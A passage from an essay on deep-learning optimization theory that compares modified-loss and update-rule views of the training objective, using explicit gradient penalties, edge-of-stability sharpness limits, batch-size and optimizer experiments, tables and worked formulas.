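In the running example, training on the modified loss changes the path. The modified loss for step size 0.1 has slope 4.8y in the y direction, instead of 4y. A step of size 0.1 multiplies y by 0.52 on this function and by 0.60 on L. The modified loss also gets its own step-size correction, so the penalty applies twice, once from the code and once from the steps. The table shows how y changes over 0.1 units of time.

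| Function in the code | Step size | Number of steps | Factor for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.1 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Modified loss | 0.1 | 1 | 0.520 |
| Modified loss | 0.05 | 2 | 0.578 |
| Modified loss | 0.01 | 10 | 0.611 |
| Modified loss | 0.001 | 100 | 0.618 |

As the steps shrink, the factor approaches 0.619, which is the modified flow's approximation to the original 0.600. The factor equals 0.600 at a step size near 0.025, but only because two errors happen to cancel there. In general, the new program stays close to the old path only if its steps are much smaller than the old ones.

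Steps of size h already contribute a penalty of (h/4)‖∇L‖², so the code has to add only the remaining ((η − h)/4)‖∇L‖². With h = 0.05, two steps on L plus this smaller penalty multiply y by 0.608. When h equals η, the added penalty is zero and the function in the code is L. The function that reproduces a given path therefore depends on the step size, and the full modified loss is the right choice only in the limit of very small steps.

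This is a problem for anyone who calls the modified loss the objective and expects to type it into the program. A defender of view one can reply that the claim was always about flows, and that the general formula for modified losses already covers this change. Applied to the new code, the formula adds a second penalty, and gradient flow on the result multiplies y by 0.551, which is much closer to 0.52 than 0.619 is. The reply is fair, but the formula still needs the loss that the program differentiates as its input, which favors view two.

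### Explicit gradient penalties

Several teams have added gradient penalties to the losses of real networks, mostly to test whether the penalties improve accuracy on new examples, as large steps and small batches often do.

In 2020 Barrett and Dherin trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adding a penalty on the squared gradient raised test accuracy by more than 12%. They treated the experiment as a control, and would have doubted that the implicit penalty accounts for the benefits of large steps if the explicit one had not helped. The result removes that doubt, but it doesn't show that large steps help for this reason. In their two-parameter model, the explicit penalty was as strong as the implicit penalty at a step size of 1. Gradient descent on the original loss would diverge at that step size, so the run with the explicit penalty doesn't imitate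 any successful run on the original loss.

Smith and colleagues made a sharper test in 2021 by asking which penalty strength works best. They trained a small Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 for 6,400 passes, without momentum. On the original loss, the step size with the best test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. They then fixed the step size at 2⁻⁹, an eighth as large, and added the batch-gradient penalty at various strengths. If the modified loss accounts for the benefit of large steps, the best penalty should be the one that belongs to a step size of 2⁻⁶, and it was. (Allowing for the penalty that the small steps already contribute would change the expected strength by only an eighth.)

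The penalty also removed most of the advantage of large steps. Without the penalty, the best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With it, the two were equal. This is good evidence for view one because the theory fixed the penalty's strength, but it is indirect because it concerns accuracy rather than the path of the parameters.

Rudoler and colleagues propose a stricter check, which is to remove the feature under study, retrain with the estimated penalty, and see whether the original weights return. They add that even a perfect match would show only that the two procedures are equivalent on the training set, not that the original training used the penalty. If two candidate penalties have parallel gradients, the method cannot identify which one is responsible.

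In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues asked whether a penalty could replace small batches. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step, and changed the procedure in stages.

| Procedure | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128, 117,000 steps | 95.70% |
| Full batch, 300 steps | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 steps, new step-size schedule | 87.36% |
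| The same, with gradient clipping | 93.85% |
| The same, with the gradient penalty | 94.70% |
| The same, with the step size doubled | 95.54% |

Computing the penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 raised the final accuracy to 95.68%, matching batch training. But longer training, the new schedule and clipping had closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap before the penalty was added. Adding the penalty without changing the step size closed less than one point.

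Geiping and colleagues also added the penalty to ordinary batch training, where it made no significant difference. They concluded that batch training already has what the penalty supplies. This fits view one, although a network at nearly 96% accuracy may have little room to improve. The last row of the table suggests another explanation. Doubling the step size helped only with the penalty and slightly lowered accuracy without it, so the penalty and the step size evidently interact in a way that the modified loss alone does not explain.

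### How a penalty shifts the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues identified an interaction that could explain such results. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with squared error and the full dataset at every step. They used step size 0.01 in two runs, one on the original loss and one with the added penalty (0.04/4)‖∇L‖², which an experimenter might use to imitate a step size of 0.04. At step size 0.01, sharpness would normally settle near 2/η = 200, but in the penalized run it settled near 78. A step size of 0.04 would have put the limit at 50, so the penalized run did not accurately imitate that step size either.

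A quadratic loss with one parameter, L = Sw²/2, shows where the number comes from. If the penalty is (τ/4)‖∇L‖², where τ is the step size to be imitated, then each step of size η multiplies w by

1 − ηS − ½ητS².

The parameter oscillates with growing amplitude when this factor is below −1, which happens when

S > (√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ.

For η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the right side is 78.08. The penalty makes the loss in the code more sharply curved than L. Where L has curvature 78.08, the penalized loss has curvature 78.08 + 0.02 × 78.08², which is 200, the usual limit. L's own sharpness is lower only because the program no longer differentiates L alone, as view two would suggest.

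*SAM operates far from home* (2023) had already found a limit of the same form for sharpness-aware minimization, which moves uphill by ρ∇L and then takes its step using the gradient there. On the quadratic, that gradient is S(1 + ρS)w, so the limit satisfies η(S + ρS²) = 2. Setting ρ = τ/2 gives the formula above. Geiping and colleagues also computed their penalty from gradients at slightly uphill points.

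An explicit penalty thus changes the flow, as the modified loss predicts, but it also lowers the sharpness at which oscillation begins. In Woodward's terms the intervention is flawed, because it can affect accuracy by a route other than the one under test. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the lower threshold produced the reported gains. They hypothesize that following the penalized flow accurately, with sufficiently small steps, would barely change the path and would not improve accuracy. They also suggest that the penalty may matter more with momentum, which strengthens the implicit version.

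The modified loss predicts the penalty strength that worked best in Smith and colleagues' experiment, but the shifted sharpness limit alone does not. By the formula, a run with step size 2⁻⁹ would need a penalty seven times that strong to have the same limit as a run with step size 2⁻⁶. This check is rough, because the formula assumes a quadratic loss and full batches.

In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) trained with large batches and recovered the accuracy of small-batch training by penalizing the squared gradients of small pieces of each batch. The benefit disappeared as the pieces grew toward the size of the whole batch. Penalizing the gradient of the whole batch also lowers the sharpness limit, so a lower limit isn't enough by itself to recover the accuracy. It could still be part of the explanation, since penalizing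 the pieces may lower the limit further.

### Changing the step size at a fixed loss

In a cleaner experiment, Barrett and Dherin kept the loss fixed and trained ResNet-18 with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2 and a batch size of 512. Larger steps led to smaller squared gradients and higher test accuracy, as the modified loss predicts.

The result could depend on when one compares the runs. Barrett and Dherin mainly compared them at their points of best test accuracy. For their digit classifiers, they also compared runs after equal numbers of steps and after equal times, and larger steps gave a smaller squared gradient relative to the loss in both cases. The choice of stopping time therefore can't be the whole explanation. But larger steps also lower the edge of stability, 2/η, so either that limit or the implicit gradient penalty could produce a flatter solution.

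Step size can affect a model's internal features even when it hardly affects the final loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), the language model OLMo-1 1B reached similar losses when fine-tuned at different step sizes, but its features moved further from their starting values when the steps were larger. Most of the difference arose early in the run. The paper's explanation is that a larger step increases this drift more than it increases the fall in the loss.

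The running example behaves similarly. From (1, 1), a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters 0.41 units and lowers L by 1.375, or 0.30 units of distance per unit of loss. A step of size 0.2 moves them 0.82 units and lowers L by 2.1, or 0.39 units per unit of loss. Ordinary steps on L are enough to produce this effect, which fits view two. A defender of view one could still try to derive the same drift from a modified loss, and the experiment does not rule this out.

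### Changing the batches

Smith and colleagues separated the effect of small-batch noise from that of step size by taking n steps on each batch, each 1/n of the usual size. Theories that attribute the benefit of small batches to noise alone predict roughly the same accuracy for every n. In the modified loss, however, the penalty is n times weaker. In a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, even though training with n = 16 took 16 times as many updates.

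This result favors view one over the noise theories. It also helps interpret a result in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, where summing the gradients of all the sampled pieces before updating lowered accuracy, for instance from 82.6% to 76.8% with momentum. Removing the variance penalty may not be the cause, because summing also reduces the number of updates per pass. Smith and colleagues' experiment shows that extra updates do not always help, though it used a different kind of network. Their own result can also be interpreted another way, because procedures with smaller n remained stable at larger step sizes. They leave open whether oscillation near the stability limit contributes to the benefit of small batches.

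Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, study that oscillation directly. With small batches, sharpness settles below 2/η, and further below when the batches are smaller. Their explanation is that batch noise keeps pushing the parameters back and forth across the valley, so the oscillation is large enough to hold sharpness down before the usual limit is reached. They derive a gap of approximately

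ηbσ²/(4a),

where a is the rate at which descent on L would raise the sharpness, b is the squared length of the sharpness gradient (leaving out any part along the oscillation), and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the oscillating direction.

In the three-parameter valley used earlier to illustrate the central flow, a is 0.03, b is 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the noise variance is 0.6, sharpness should settle about 0.5 below the limit of 20. Making batches four times as large cuts the variance to a quarter and the gap to about 0.125. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, the variance penalty in Smith and colleagues' modified loss is constant and has zero gradient, so their loss predicts no gap.

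Liao and colleagues varied the batch size and step size for several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 and report that the measured gaps agreed with the formula. This favors view two, because L, the noise and the update rule together predict the response to a change that the first-order modified loss can miss. A defender of view one could add a sharpness penalty whose strength depends on the noise, as the central flow does for oscillation without noise.

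*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that in batch training, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient stays near 2/η. The paper proves that training can be unstable when this average exceeds 2/η, even if the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η. As in the penalized run, the limit applies to the function that the program differentiates at each step, which here is the loss on one batch.

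### Changing the optimizer

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) changed the optimizer while keeping the task and the error measure fixed. They trained four kinds of network to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, using stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon. To rule out chance differences, they also gave each optimizer the same initial weights and the same data in the same order.

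In eleven of twelve comparisons, forecasts from different optimizers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, where changing the optimizer made no more difference than repeating the run. Forecasts from different optimizers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

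A low forecasting error therefore did not determine which function the network learned. This supports view two's requirement that a candidate objective come with a rule for how the parameters move. But the experiment cannot identify the objective, because Cortesi and colleagues did not change the loss while holding the optimizer fixed. Under view one, each optimizer could have its own modified loss, though they did not test any. They also tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each optimizer, so some of the divergence may come from these settings rather than from how the optimizers use the gradient.

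Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that engineers should choose optimizers partly for the kinds of solution they produce, as they already do with network architectures. An engineer who followed this advice would express part of the purpose of training through the update rule. Defenders of view four could then point out that reading the loss in the code would not reveal everything the engineer wanted.
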